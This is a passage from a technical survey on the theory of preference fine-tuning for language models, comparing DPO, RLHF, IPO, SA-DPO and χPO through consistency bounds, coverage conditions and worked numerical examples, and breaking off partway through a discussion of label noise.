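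Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a different condition for the two methods to agree in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that the equivalence fails if the reference model disfavours a preferred response so strongly that even the optimal RLHF policy gives it less probability than the rejected one. But with an unrestricted model and exact preference probabilities, DPO and RLHF still have the same optimum in that case, and it may leave the preferred response less probable. The condition is useful for telling when the shared optimum gets the order of raw probabilities right, but DPO's derivation does not require it. Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, adds constraints that favour the correct raw order, so it has a different goal from standard RLHF.

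### When both models can express the reward

Two-stage training often does better in practice even when the reward model and the language model share an architecture. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that two-stage and direct training have the same optimum if both models can express the same rewards and the language model class contains the optimal policy. They tested this on summarization with Pythia models, giving both methods the same starting model and human preferences. To remove differences between optimizers, they also used DPO for the second stage. They sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the learned reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method consistently beat ordinary DPO by 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data varied.

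One proposed explanation for the advantage of training a reward model first is that a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximizes it, so a network can learn it from fewer examples. A reward model only has to score finished text, while a language model must choose each token according to how good the possible continuations are. As this explanation predicts, the advantage almost vanished when the summaries had only two words. It also vanished when the reward was the overlap with a human-written summary, which a reward model can score only if it encodes that summary. The second result also has a simpler explanation, since a reward model that predicts the overlap poorly would give the second stage of training little useful guidance.

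Shi and colleagues prove a version of this argument for responses of two tokens. If the true reward depends on only k of d features, reward learning can reach an error of about k log(d)/n from n comparisons, while DPO's error is at least about d/n. With 1,000 features, ten of which matter, DPO's bound is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants. DPO loses the benefit of the simple reward because the language model's first-token scores must also reflect the value of the possible second tokens. However, the reward estimator that achieves the faster rate has to search over subsets of features. For a computationally efficient alternative, they prove only an error of about √(k log(d)/n), which is no better than d/n at the large sample sizes where their lower bound for DPO applies. In their experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit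 reward as the data became scarcer.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute that the difficulty of generation holds implicit rewards back. They trained Pythia 1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph exactly once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3 per cent of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model, even though the language model behind it never produced a correct cycle.

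They attribute the usual gap to how the two kinds of model generalize. A separate reward model scores an internal representation of the whole response, and similar representations tend to receive similar scores. Implicit rewards depend more on the particular tokens, so raising the reward of one response may not raise that of a paraphrase, and may even lower it. In tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, implicit rewards usually did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated responses, but did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new domains for both.

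## Does a low loss guarantee correct ranking of similar responses?

A limited model can also weaken the link between loss and ranking when two responses are very similar. If every model that training could produce gives them almost the same score, the right order has almost the same loss as the wrong one. Mohri and Zhong use this to prove that no standard preference loss has a useful guarantee for a broad class of neural networks, and they conclude that a target margin is necessary. The theorem is correct but does not support that conclusion, because it concerns pairs that the available models can hardly score differently, and adding a target margin to the loss does not change this.

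### H-consistency and the minimizability gap

Classical consistency can be a poor guide when the set H of available models is limited. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, points to earlier experiments by Long and Servedio in which losses that fail the classical test did much better than one that passes it. Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *H-Consistency Bounds for Surrogate Loss Minimizers*, therefore compare a model only with others in the same set H. Applied to ranking, their bounds have the form

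E(h) − E*(H) + M ≤ Γ( L(h) − L*(H) + M_Φ ).

Here E(h) is the ranking error of a model h and E*(H) is the lowest ranking error of any model in H. L(h) and L*(H) are the corresponding values of the surrogate loss. The inequality must hold for every model in H and every distribution of prompts, pairs and judgments. Γ is a function that never decreases, and the bound is useful only if Γ(t) approaches zero as t does.

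M and M_Φ are the minimizability gaps of the ranking error and the loss. Each gap is the lowest average error or loss that a single model in H can reach, minus the average from choosing the best model in H separately for each pair. The gap is zero if H contains every function, or if one model in H is best for every pair.

The earlier example with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1 has a large gap. Its model can only express implicit rewards of the form u, −u and 0. Each pair has a value of u that fits it exactly, but with equal counts the best single value for all pairs has a loss 0.14 higher per pair, so M_Φ is 0.14. M is 0.15, because every value of u other than zero puts at least one pair in the wrong order. With Γ(t) = √(2t), as in the inequality of Wills and colleagues, the bound then allows an excess ranking error of 0.38 even at the minimum of the loss. The model at that minimum has the best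 order that H permits, so the bound can be very loose.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) prove in *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* that Γ grows like a square root near zero for every smooth convex loss whose first and second derivatives at zero are nonzero, whereas piecewise-linear losses such as the hinge allow a linear Γ. Near the optimum, smooth losses therefore differ mainly in their minimizability gaps. These rates require H to be complete, meaning that for any input and any number, some model in H outputs that number. In ranking, the relevant output is the difference between two responses' scores, and H may be unable to produce a large difference when the responses are nearly identical.

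### A pair that no model can separate

The negative theorem makes three assumptions about H. First, H contains a constant model, which gives every response the same score. Second, for any pair of responses, H contains a model that orders them correctly, whichever one the judges prefer. Third, for every ε > 0, some pair of responses has scores that differ by less than ε under every model in H. Mohri and Zhong call this last property equicontinuity, although their version is weaker than the usual one. It holds, for example, if the same limit on how fast scores can change with the input applies to every model in H.

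By the theorem, any valid Γ satisfies Γ(t) ≥ 1 for all t under these assumptions. The bound is therefore trivial, because the excess ranking error can never exceed one.

To prove this, suppose that Γ is continuous at zero. We choose ε = 0.01 and a pair y and y′ whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in H, and we consider a population that contains only this pair, with every judge preferring y′. Some model in H ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest ranking error is zero. The constant model ties the two responses, and Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a preference for y, so its ranking error is one. Its logistic loss is log 2, or 0.6931, and no model in H can have a loss below log(1 + e^−0.01), or 0.6882. The constant model is therefore within 0.005 of the lowest possible loss, even though it misranks the only pair. With a single pair both minimizability gaps are zero, so Γ(0.005)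 must be at least one. Smaller values of ε give the same bound at ever smaller excess losses, so by continuity Γ(0) must also be at least one.

For DPO, the constant model is the reference model, because all implicit rewards are zero before training.

The new paper's argument applies to preference fine-tuning a result about ranking in general from Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), *H-Consistency Bounds for Pairwise Misranking Loss Surrogates*.

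### What the theorem rules out

The convention about ties simplifies the proof but is not essential, because H also contains a model that strictly reverses the pair. That model's scores also differ by less than 0.01, so its loss is within 0.01 of the minimum.

The order of the choices matters much more. The proof picks the pair after Γ is fixed, so it shows that no single Γ works for every population, but a particular population can still have a good bound. Suppose that judges are unanimous and that for each pair some model in H can score the preferred response at least 1 higher than the other. A wrong order or a tie then gives a loss at least 0.38 above that of the best available score difference. If the average excess loss over the best choice for each pair is 0.02, the model can get at most about 5 per cent of pairs wrong. If the achievable lead is only 0.1, that limit is 41 per cent.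 Reliability declines gradually as pairs become harder to separate, and pairs that no model can separate reduce it only in proportion to how common they are.

A low average logistic loss guarantees that most pairs are ranked correctly, but a low excess loss does not. A misranked or tied pair has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so the share of such pairs is at most the average loss divided by 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore guarantees that about 90 per cent of the pairs are in the right order. According to the paper's abstract, minimizing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but this is true of the excess loss and not of the loss itself. In the proof, the constant model's loss is 0.6931, so anyone watching the training run would see that the model had made no progress.

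In the proof, all models in H, including the best one, are limited to small score differences. Mohri and Zhong explain the failure differently in a summary for lay readers, where they say that a model can "cheat" by making these differences vanishingly small. But shrinking the difference raises the loss when a model can separate two responses and judges clearly prefer one.

The third assumption is also doubtful for language models. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models satisfy it because networks are continuous functions, but the assumption requires one limit that holds for all the networks together, which the continuity of each network does not guarantee. If the weights can grow freely, some network can give very different log probabilities to two responses that differ by a single token. The assumption is more plausible for a short fine-tuning run, because the weights cannot move far.

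The same paper proves that plain DPO is consistent, without any target margin, in a setting that drops the equicontinuity assumption. The setting has a finite set of pairs with unanimous judges, a model that can order all of them correctly, and logits (the scores from which a network computes its probabilities) that can be multiplied by any positive number. Scaling up the logits of a model that orders every pair correctly widens every margin without limit, so the DPO loss can approach zero, and ranking error is zero once the loss is low enough. A set of models that allows this rescaling and can order any pair either way cannot satisfy equicontinuity, because rescaling can make any nonzero difference arbitrarily large.

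### Leaving out similar pairs

One remedy is to let the model decline to rank responses that are too close together. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) assigns a fixed penalty to each pair closer than some distance r and proves bounds for the remaining pairs. For linear models with weights of norm at most W, the excess error is at most the excess hinge loss divided by min(Wr, 1). With W = 1 and r = 0.1, an excess loss of 0.02 therefore allows an excess error of up to 0.2.

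They tested the idea with an image network trained to order pairs of pictures by class number. It misranked 8.33 per cent of pairs. With r = 0.3, no pairs were close enough for the network to abstain. The costs they report for r = 0.7 imply that the network abstained on about 7 per cent of pairs and would have misranked 11 per cent of these, compared with 8 per cent of the rest. Similar pairs were somewhat harder to rank, but the network came nowhere near the complete failure that the theorem allows. A developer could do something comparable in preference fine-tuning by removing near-identical responses from the data.

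### Hard margins and shifted losses

Mohri and Zhong prefer to keep all pairs and add a margin. Their first version restricts H to models that separate every two responses by at least γ. A model that ranks a pair wrongly then has a margin of −γ or worse, while some other model in H achieves +γ. For the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−βm)), where m is the difference of log ratios, the loss at −γ exceeds the loss at +γ by exactly βγ. On a pair with preference probability η, the wrong order therefore costs at least (2η − 1) · βγ in extra loss, and it adds 2η − 1 to the ranking error. Dividing one by the other gives

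E(h) − E*(H) + M ≤ (1/(βγ)) · (L(h) − L*(H) + M_Φ).

With β = 0.1 and γ = 10, the coefficient is 1. If the gaps are also zero and the excess loss is 0.02, the excess ranking error is at most 0.02, compared with 0.2 under the square-root bound.

Hardly any useful model meets the condition. If the scores of a thousand responses must all be at least γ apart, they must span at least 999γ. Mohri and Zhong also point out that a continuous model that prefers y for one prompt and y′ for another must score the two responses equally for some prompt in between. Decision trees, models with rounded outputs, and models whose preferences never depend on the prompt can meet the condition.

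Their second version puts the margin into the loss, as SimPO does, and replaces Φ(m) by Φ(m − γ). A pair in the wrong order then has a loss of at least Φ(−γ), so ranking error is at most the average shifted loss divided by Φ(−γ). Rearranging this gives a bound with a coefficient of 1/Φ(−γ) and an additional term, the margin approximation gap:

A = (average of the lowest shifted loss on each pair) / Φ(−γ) − (average of the lowest ranking error on each pair).

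The gap can vanish when judges are unanimous and scores can grow without limit, but not when judges disagree. For a pair with η = 0.7, β = 1 and γ = 1, and no limit on the score difference, the shifted loss is lowest at a difference of 1.43, where it equals 1.105. Since Φ(−1) is 1.313, the first term is 1.105/1.313 = 0.84. Even the right order disagrees with 30 per cent of judgments, so the gap is 0.84 − 0.30 = 0.54. Ranking the pair wrongly raises the error from 0.3 to 0.7, an increase of only 0.4. The bound therefore holds for either order and cannot show whether this pair is ranked correctly.

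A larger margin reduces the gap a little. The gap falls below 0.4 when γ reaches about 4.7, far above the 0.5 to 1.5 that worked well for SimPO. It never falls below 0.3, because for any convex loss the average of Φ(d − γ) and Φ(−d − γ) is at least Φ(−γ), so the gap is at least the share of judgments that the best ranking gets wrong. If the best ranking agrees with 80 per cent of judgments, the bound still allows a model that agrees with only 60 per cent, however low its loss. When scores are unrestricted, the older square-root bound for plain DPO is better because it goes to zero as the excess loss does.

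### Is a target margin necessary?

Mohri and Zhong describe a margin as both necessary and sufficient for consistency, and say their theory justifies SimPO. But their negative theorem applies to any continuous loss that never increases with the margin, including a shifted loss. In the example with ε = 0.01, the shifted logistic loss with γ = 1 is 1.313 for the constant model and at least 1.306 for every other model in H, so the constant model is again almost optimal despite being wrong. The shifted bound remains valid for this population only because its approximation gap is 0.994, which allows almost any error.

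The hard margin removes the problem, but it is a stronger condition than consistency needs. As the calculation with a lead of 1 shows, it is enough that some model in H can separate each pair. The other models may give smaller differences or ties, since the loss penalizes them. A bound that covers all populations therefore needs a positive lower limit on what the models can achieve, but a target margin in the loss is neither necessary nor sufficient by itself.

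Mohri and Zhong note that adding a target margin γ to the exponential loss does not change the best model, because it multiplies the loss of every pair by the same factor, e^γ.

### SA-DPO

A uniform margin treats a pair of paraphrases like a pair of opposite answers. Structure-Aware DPO (SA-DPO) instead makes the target margin proportional to the distance Δ between the two responses. With h for the difference of log ratios between the preferred and the rejected response, the loss for one pair is

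−log σ( βh − τ · Δ(y⁺, y⁻) ).

The target margin for a pair of responses is the distance Δ between them multiplied by a constant τ. In the main experiments, Δ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes to represent their meaning. Mohri and Zhong chose τ = 3.4 to give an average target margin of 0.7, so the average distance was about 0.2. A pair at a distance of 0.02 would have a target margin of about 0.07, and a pair at a distance of 0.5 would have a target margin of 1.7.

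Other suggested similarity measures for SA-DPO are edit distance for code and the gap between two scores from a trusted reward model. The choice matters because similar texts can differ in quality. Adding the word "not" to an answer can reverse its meaning while barely changing its embedding, and one wrong character can stop a program from running. A measure based on text similarity therefore gives SA-DPO its smallest target margins on pairs where a clear preference is most important.

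SA-DPO's loss does not quite match its theory, because the theorem divides each pair's loss by Φ(−τΔ) and SA-DPO does not. Dividing by this factor would give the pair at distance 0.02 about 2.6 times the weight of the pair at 0.5, so the loss would emphasize near-synonyms.

Other methods adjust the margin or the weight for each pair. Yang and colleagues use a margin that grows as the reference model's probabilities for the two responses fall. Setting the margin's scale to zero gives plain DPO. *GapPO*, a method for data with quality scores, changes the pair's weight instead. It gives a pair scored 4.8 and 1.2 twelve times the weight of one scored 3.2 and 2.9.

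For similar pairs, SA-DPO sets a smaller target margin than SimPO, but DPO has no target margin at all. Since τΔ is positive for any two distinct responses, SA-DPO always pushes at least as hard as DPO to separate them. Mohri and Zhong nevertheless say that DPO forces a model to invent differences between synonyms and that SA-DPO relaxes this pressure.

In a test on synonyms, Mohri and Zhong fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 100 pairs of responses with the same meaning and small differences in wording, using τ = 5. DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and an average margin of about 1.70, while SA-DPO ended with a loss of 0.003 and an average margin of about 6.32. If neither response in a pair is better, the SA-DPO model has learned a much stronger false preference than the DPO model, although Mohri and Zhong describe SA-DPO as converged and DPO as stalled.

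The target margin seems too small to explain the difference. The reported loss and margin imply an average target of about 0.5. In a simple model of training, where each margin grows in proportion to its gradient weight, a target of 0.5 would raise the final margin from 1.70 to only about 2.05. Some other difference between the two runs may have contributed.

### Do steeper losses help limited models?

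Suppose that no model in H can separate two responses by more than K, and that the target margin γ is larger than K. The loss then cannot reach zero even on a correctly ranked pair. Mohri and Zhong define the margin-capacity profile as the ratio

ρ = Φ(K − γ) / Φ(−γ),

which is the lowest achievable loss on a pair with unanimous judges, divided by the loss of a tie. A smaller ratio gives a tighter bound on ranking error. For the hinge loss raised to the power k, max(0, 1 − m)^k before the shift, the ratio is (1 − K/(1 + γ))^k. For the logistic loss it is roughly 1 − K/γ when γ is large. They conclude that the cubic hinge is best for limited models, followed by the squared hinge and IPO's squared loss, with the logistic loss last. Losses that level off for very negative margins do badly too, because their ratio approaches one as γ grows.

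Raising a number below one to a higher power always makes it smaller, so by this measure a tenth-power hinge would be better still. The ranking of the losses also depends on unanimous judges. We can repeat the calculation for K = 1 and γ = 2 with judges who split 70 to 30, again allowing the best score difference up to K:

| Loss | Normalized loss, unanimous judges | Normalized loss, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
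| Logistic, β = 1 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Squared hinge | 0.44 | 0.84 |
| Cubic hinge | 0.30 | 0.88 |

The cubic hinge goes from best to worst when judgments disagree, because it heavily penalizes the dissenting 30 per cent. None of the values in the last column is a useful bound, since even a reversed ranking disagrees with only 70 per cent of judgments.

To test the predicted order, Mohri and Zhong trained a small set of added weights in Llama 3 8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, which contains human comparisons of helpful and harmless answers, with a target margin of 1. After 550 steps, ranking accuracy averaged over five runs was 71.6 per cent with DPO, 94.5 per cent with IPO and 99.7 per cent with the cubic hinge. The order is as predicted, but the last two figures are suspiciously high. Reward models usually match only about 70 to 75 per cent of unseen judgments in this data set, partly because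 the judges often disagree. An accuracy of 99.7 per cent probably means that the model memorized its training labels, including the mistaken ones. The experiment supports the claim that a steep loss fits a given set of pairs faster, but not that it leads to better ranking of new pairs.

### Accuracy and win rate

The main comparison used two preference data sets, UltraFeedback with Llama 3 8B and DPO-Mix-7k with Qwen2.5 7B. Mohri and Zhong split the test pairs at the median semantic distance and also reported results for a hard subset of UltraFeedback, the most ambiguous 20 per cent of pairs. All figures are averages over five runs.

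| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, more distinct half | 0.766 | 0.780 | 0.790 |
| UltraFeedback, more similar half | 0.716 | 0.722 | 0.734 |
| UltraFeedback, hard subset | 0.590 | 0.650 | 0.700 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more distinct half | 0.774 | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| DPO-Mix-7k, more similar half | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.746 |

SA-DPO was the most accurate in every row, and its large lead on the hard subset is the best evidence for adapting the margin to the pair. The other rows fit the theory less well. If DPO's weakness were similar responses, SA-DPO should gain more on the similar half than on the distinct half, but on both data sets it gained slightly less.

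SA-DPO's whole gain over DPO on UltraFeedback's similar half also comes from the hard subset. Accuracy on that subset improved by 0.110, which would raise the half's accuracy by 0.022 if the subset is a fifth of the half, or by 0.044 if it is a fifth of all test pairs and so two fifths of the half. The half's accuracy rose by only 0.018, so SA-DPO was no better than DPO on the remaining similar pairs and may have been worse.

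The comparison with SimPO has another weakness. Mohri and Zhong searched for SimPO's best target margin and found it to be 0.7, but they fixed β at 1, whereas Meng and colleagues got good results with values from 2 to 2.5. The 0.7 result also conflicts with the theory, which, when scores are effectively unbounded, recommends the largest margin that training can tolerate.

They also compared written answers from the Qwen models on 200 prompts from MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions. PairRM, a network trained to pick the better of two answers, picked SA-DPO's answer over DPO's 58.5 per cent of the time. With one comparison per prompt, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 52 to 65 per cent. They did not compare SA-DPO with SimPO in this way, so the win rate does not show how much of the benefit comes from adapting the margin and how much from having one at all.

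## What do these losses favour when each pair is labelled once?

Most of the optima worked out so far use exact preference probabilities. A typical data set has only one label per pair, so the observed share of judges who prefer the first response is always 0 or 1, whatever η is.

How much this matters depends on whether the model can fit each pair separately. Suppose a data set contains 1,000 very similar pairs, each with η = 0.8 and a single label, and 800 of the labels favour the same kind of response. If the model must give every pair the same margin, the logistic loss is lowest at the correct margin, log 4 (about 1.39). If the model can tell the pairs apart, it can reach a lower loss by giving 800 of them a huge positive margin and the other 200 a huge negative one. Consistency theory describes the first case, in which the number of pairs grows while the set of models stays fixed. A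 large model that makes several passes over a small data set may be closer to the second case.

### Why β no longer limits the drift

With one label per pair, the logistic loss has no finite minimiser. DPO's optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by (η / (1 − η))^(1/β), which is infinite for every β when the observed preference η is 1. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made this their main argument for IPO. If the true η is 0.8 and β is 1, the odds should rise fourfold, but training on a single label pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero. A few more labels help only slowly, since five judges will still be unanimous on such a pair about a third of the time.

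The value of β affects how fast the model drifts. Let h be the difference of log ratios between the preferred and the rejected response, so that the margin m equals βh. If h follows its own gradient, it eventually grows like log(β²t)/β, where t is training time. Raising a large h by another 10 then multiplies the total training time by about 2.7 when β = 0.1, and by about 22,000 when β = 1. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) also says that β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but cannot change where training ends up.

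In principle, a separate reward model has the same problem, because fitting unanimous labels exactly requires infinite reward differences. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is less severe for RLHF in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its outputs finite. The divergence penalty in the second stage can then keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to regularize.

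### What IPO's finite target changes

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximize the average log-odds of winning, minus the divergence penalty. Raising a preference probability from 0.98 to 0.99 then adds about as much to the objective as raising it from 0.50 to 0.67, and the log-odds grow without limit as the probability approaches one. IPO instead maximizes the average preference probability, which cannot exceed one.

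Suppose there are only two responses, the reference model gives each half the time, and judges always prefer the first. DPO's optimum always gives the first response, for any β. IPO's optimum gives it with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 0.993 for β = 0.1, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.51 for β = 10. β therefore again controls the distance from the reference model. In an experiment with three responses, where each pair was labelled once and the labels all agreed with a single ranking, DPO converged to the top response at every β tested. At β = 1, IPO's optimum gives the three responses 45, 32 and 23 per cent of the time.

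However, a finite target does not recover the strength of a preference. If the model can fit each pair separately, IPO gives every labelled pair the same margin of 1/(2β), whether judges would split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. If the one judge who labelled a pair held the minority view, the model learns that margin in the wrong direction.

An additional label can also weaken a preference that IPO learns, even when the label agrees with that preference. If B is labelled better than A and C better than B, IPO puts C ahead of A by twice the target. Fisch and colleagues show that adding a third label, C over A, reduces this lead to four thirds of the target. With β = 0.1, the lead falls from 10 to 6.7, and C's advantage in odds falls from a factor of about 22,000 to about 790.

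As with DPO, a policy with zero IPO loss can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the reference model favours the rejected response by a factor of more than e^(1/(2β)). For β = 0.1, that factor is only 148, and the probabilities of long responses often differ by much more.

Like a Borda count, IPO's optimum depends on which pairs appear in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the optimum as an explicit function of the preferences, the sampling distribution and the reference model. The formula requires every response to have some chance of appearing in the data.

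### Only the ratio matters

For a given reference model, the DPO and IPO losses on a pair depend only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities. Neither loss changes if both probabilities fall by the same factor and the lost probability goes to a third response.

Suppose the reference model gives three responses equal probability, β is 0.1, and the data contain one label, which prefers the first response to the second. We can compare three possible models:

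| Preferred | Rejected | Not in the data | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.559 | 4.5 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.99 | 0.147 | 180 |
| 0.01 | 0.000067 | 0.99 | 0.474 | 0.0 |

The first model nearly always gives the preferred response, yet both of the others have a lower DPO loss. IPO penalizes the second model heavily because that model's ratio overshoots the target. But the third model has the target ratio, so it minimizes the IPO loss even though it gives the preferred response only 1 per cent of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge that IPO has infinitely many optimal solutions when the data omit a response that the model can write.

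Fisch and colleagues analyse DPO under the assumptions that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability independently. They prove that a model is then a global minimizer, in the limit, exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero. The preferred responses' probabilities can be arbitrarily small, so the minimizers include models that almost never produce any response in the data.

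No language model meets the second assumption, but Fisch and colleagues argue that the setting is closer to practice than it seems, because each pair in a data set has only one or a few labels and models have far more weights than there are pairs.

Losing the divergence penalty may also harm abilities that the preference data do not cover. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training with either DPO or IPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data substantially lowered performance on sentence completion (HellaSwag) and mathematics (GSM8K and MATH). Adding a separate regularization term reduced the drop.

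### A penalty on the responses in the data only

Pipano and colleagues show that the same freedom exists even with exact preference probabilities and finite rewards. They change the RLHF objective so that the divergence penalty covers only the set S of responses that the data contain for a prompt:

E[r(x, y)] − β · Σ π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), with the sum running over y in S.

Their first lemma proves that this objective leads to exactly the same DPO loss, even though part of the penalty is missing. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response in S to another must not change the objective. The difference between the two responses' rewards must therefore equal β times the difference between their log ratios, as in the ordinary derivation, and the remaining steps are the same.

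Their second lemma shows that if some response outside S has a reward at least as high as that of a response in S, the optimum of the restricted objective gives the response in S at most 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its reference probability. The penalty for each response is proportional to t · log t, where t is its probability ratio to the reference model, and this function is lowest at t = 1/e. If t is any higher, moving the excess probability to the response outside S lowers the penalty without lowering the reward. The condition is easy to meet, because S usually contains two responses and almost every possible text lies outside it.

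We can check this with three equally probable responses, β = 0.1, and rewards of 1 for the preferred response, 0 for the rejected one and 1 for a third response that is not in the data. The ordinary RLHF objective raises the preferred response's probability from 0.33 to 0.50. The restricted objective lowers it to 0.12 and gives the third response 0.88. Under both objectives, the preferred response is e¹⁰ times as probable as the rejected one, so the DPO loss is the same.

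The lemmas show which solutions the DPO loss permits, but they don't determine which one training reaches. Both solutions in this example minimize the loss, and so does any other model with the same ratio. If each response has its own adjustable score and training starts from the reference model, gradient descent raises the preferred response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. Their probabilities end at about 0.993, 0.00005 and 0.007, respectively, so the preferred response becomes more likely. In a language model, responses share weights, and the outcome depends on the network, the optimizer and when training stops. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that their theory describes optimal solutions and leaves out training dynamics. They use the lemmas to design a loss, SquaredPO, for which the factor is 1 instead of 1/e.

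### Which responses the data must contain

If the loss on labelled pairs does not control other responses, a guarantee for offline training has to depend on which responses the data include. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, study this question for pairs sampled from the reference model. Their strongest condition, global coverage, requires a constant C such that

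π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every response y and every model π that training could produce. They prove that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to guarantee convergence to the optimal policy. Two-stage RLHF needs the bound only for models within a limited divergence of the reference model.

The difference arises because the two methods measure divergence from the reference model on different responses. RLHF samples from the current model during training, so it can penalize a shift towards unusual responses without new human labels. DPO evaluates only the responses in the data, and Song and colleagues prove that the trained model's divergence from the reference model can be infinite when the data has only partial coverage.

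Global coverage is hard to achieve for text. If the reference model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of one half, the whole response has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. C must then be at least 10³⁰ if some available model always gives that response. Even the weaker condition is demanding. A model with a divergence of 5 from the reference model can give one response half the time, which can make that response tens of thousands of times more probable than it is under the reference model.

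Gopalan and colleagues question how far the negative result applies. Its proof constructs an implicit reward that is close to the true reward on average but belongs to a model far from the reference, and they say it is unclear whether DPO would ever produce this reward. Their three-response example showed that full coverage is not enough either.

Song and colleagues also propose a compromise, HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), which applies the DPO loss to the fixed pairs and uses unlabelled samples from the current model to penalize divergence from the reference model. On summarization, HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference model. It also did better on general chat benchmarks.

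### χPO

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) seek a guarantee that holds with incomplete data and no sampling during training. They measure how well the data cover a model π by its coverage coefficient, the average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. The coefficient is 1 for the reference model, and for a model that always gives the same response to a prompt, it is 1 divided by that response's probability under the reference model.

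The coefficient equals one plus twice the chi-squared divergence of π from the reference model. A chi-squared penalty therefore makes a model pay directly for moving to responses that the data cover poorly. χPO adds this penalty to the usual Kullback-Leibler one, which changes the DPO loss to

−log σ( βφ(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − βφ(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ), where φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses log z where χPO uses φ(z). χPO also clips the margin at twice the maximum reward, R. At χPO's optimum, a response's probability can increase by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) for DPO. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 11 and 22,000, ignoring constants.

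Huang and colleagues prove that, for a suitable β, χPO's expected reward falls short of that of any chosen comparison model by at most about

V · e²ᴿ · √(C · log(N/δ) / n),

where C is now the comparison model's coverage coefficient, n is the number of pairs, N is the number of available models, V bounds the differences between implicit rewards, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The data therefore have to cover only the model one hopes to match. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the worst-covered model in the whole class. Adding a supervised loss on good responses to DPO does not achieve the same guarantee, unless the class of models has a convexity property that language models lack.

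The theorem assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the pairs come from the reference model, and that the available models include the optimum of the new objective. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can have a guarantee of this type if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't hold. The best β also depends on C, which is unknown, and a choice that ignores C gives an error proportional to C instead of √C. The bound is useful for understanding how the error scales, but not for planning a data set, because the factor e²ᴿ is about 22,000 for rewards between 0 and 5.

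χPO does not remove the degenerate solutions for a single labelled pair. In the earlier table, its loss is 0.458 for the model that gives the preferred response 90 per cent of the time and 0.147 for the one that gives it 1 per cent of the time with a rejected probability of 10⁻¹⁰. The guarantee needs many pairs from the reference model, and in that example five out of nine such pairs would include the third response.

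Pipano and colleagues compared χPO with DPO by training Llama 3 8B on summaries for up to four passes through the data. GPT-4 judged each trained model against the starting model:

| Passes through the data | DPO win rate | χPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 51.2% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 48.3% |

DPO's decline is expected from a loss with no finite minimum, and χPO largely prevents it. But after a single pass the two perform about equally, and neither is much better than the starting model. The experiment used a weak penalty (β = 0.01), so DPO might decline later with a larger β.

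### Wrong labels

With one label per pair, a mistake looks the same as a minority opinion. Suppose that each label is flipped with probability ε, regardless of the pair. A preference probability of η then becomes

η′ = ½ + (1 − 2ε)(η − ½).

With ε = 0.2, a preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74. The majority favours the same response as long as ε is below one half, so a loss that is consistent for single pairs still gets the order right with enough data.

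However, the flipped preferences no longer fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. For scores of 0, 1 and 2 and ε = 0.2, the log-odds are 0.57 for each adjacent pair and 0.99 for the outer pair, whereas under the model the outer value would equal the sum of the adjacent ones, 1.14. With equal pair counts, minimising the logistic loss still gives the right order, because the fitted scores rank responses by their average win probability, and flipping shrinks all these averages towards one half by the same factor. The order can change when the counts are very unequal.

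If ℓ(m) is the logistic loss and we know ε, there are two simple ways to correct the loss. Label smoothing, often called conservative DPO, treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε:

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + εm.

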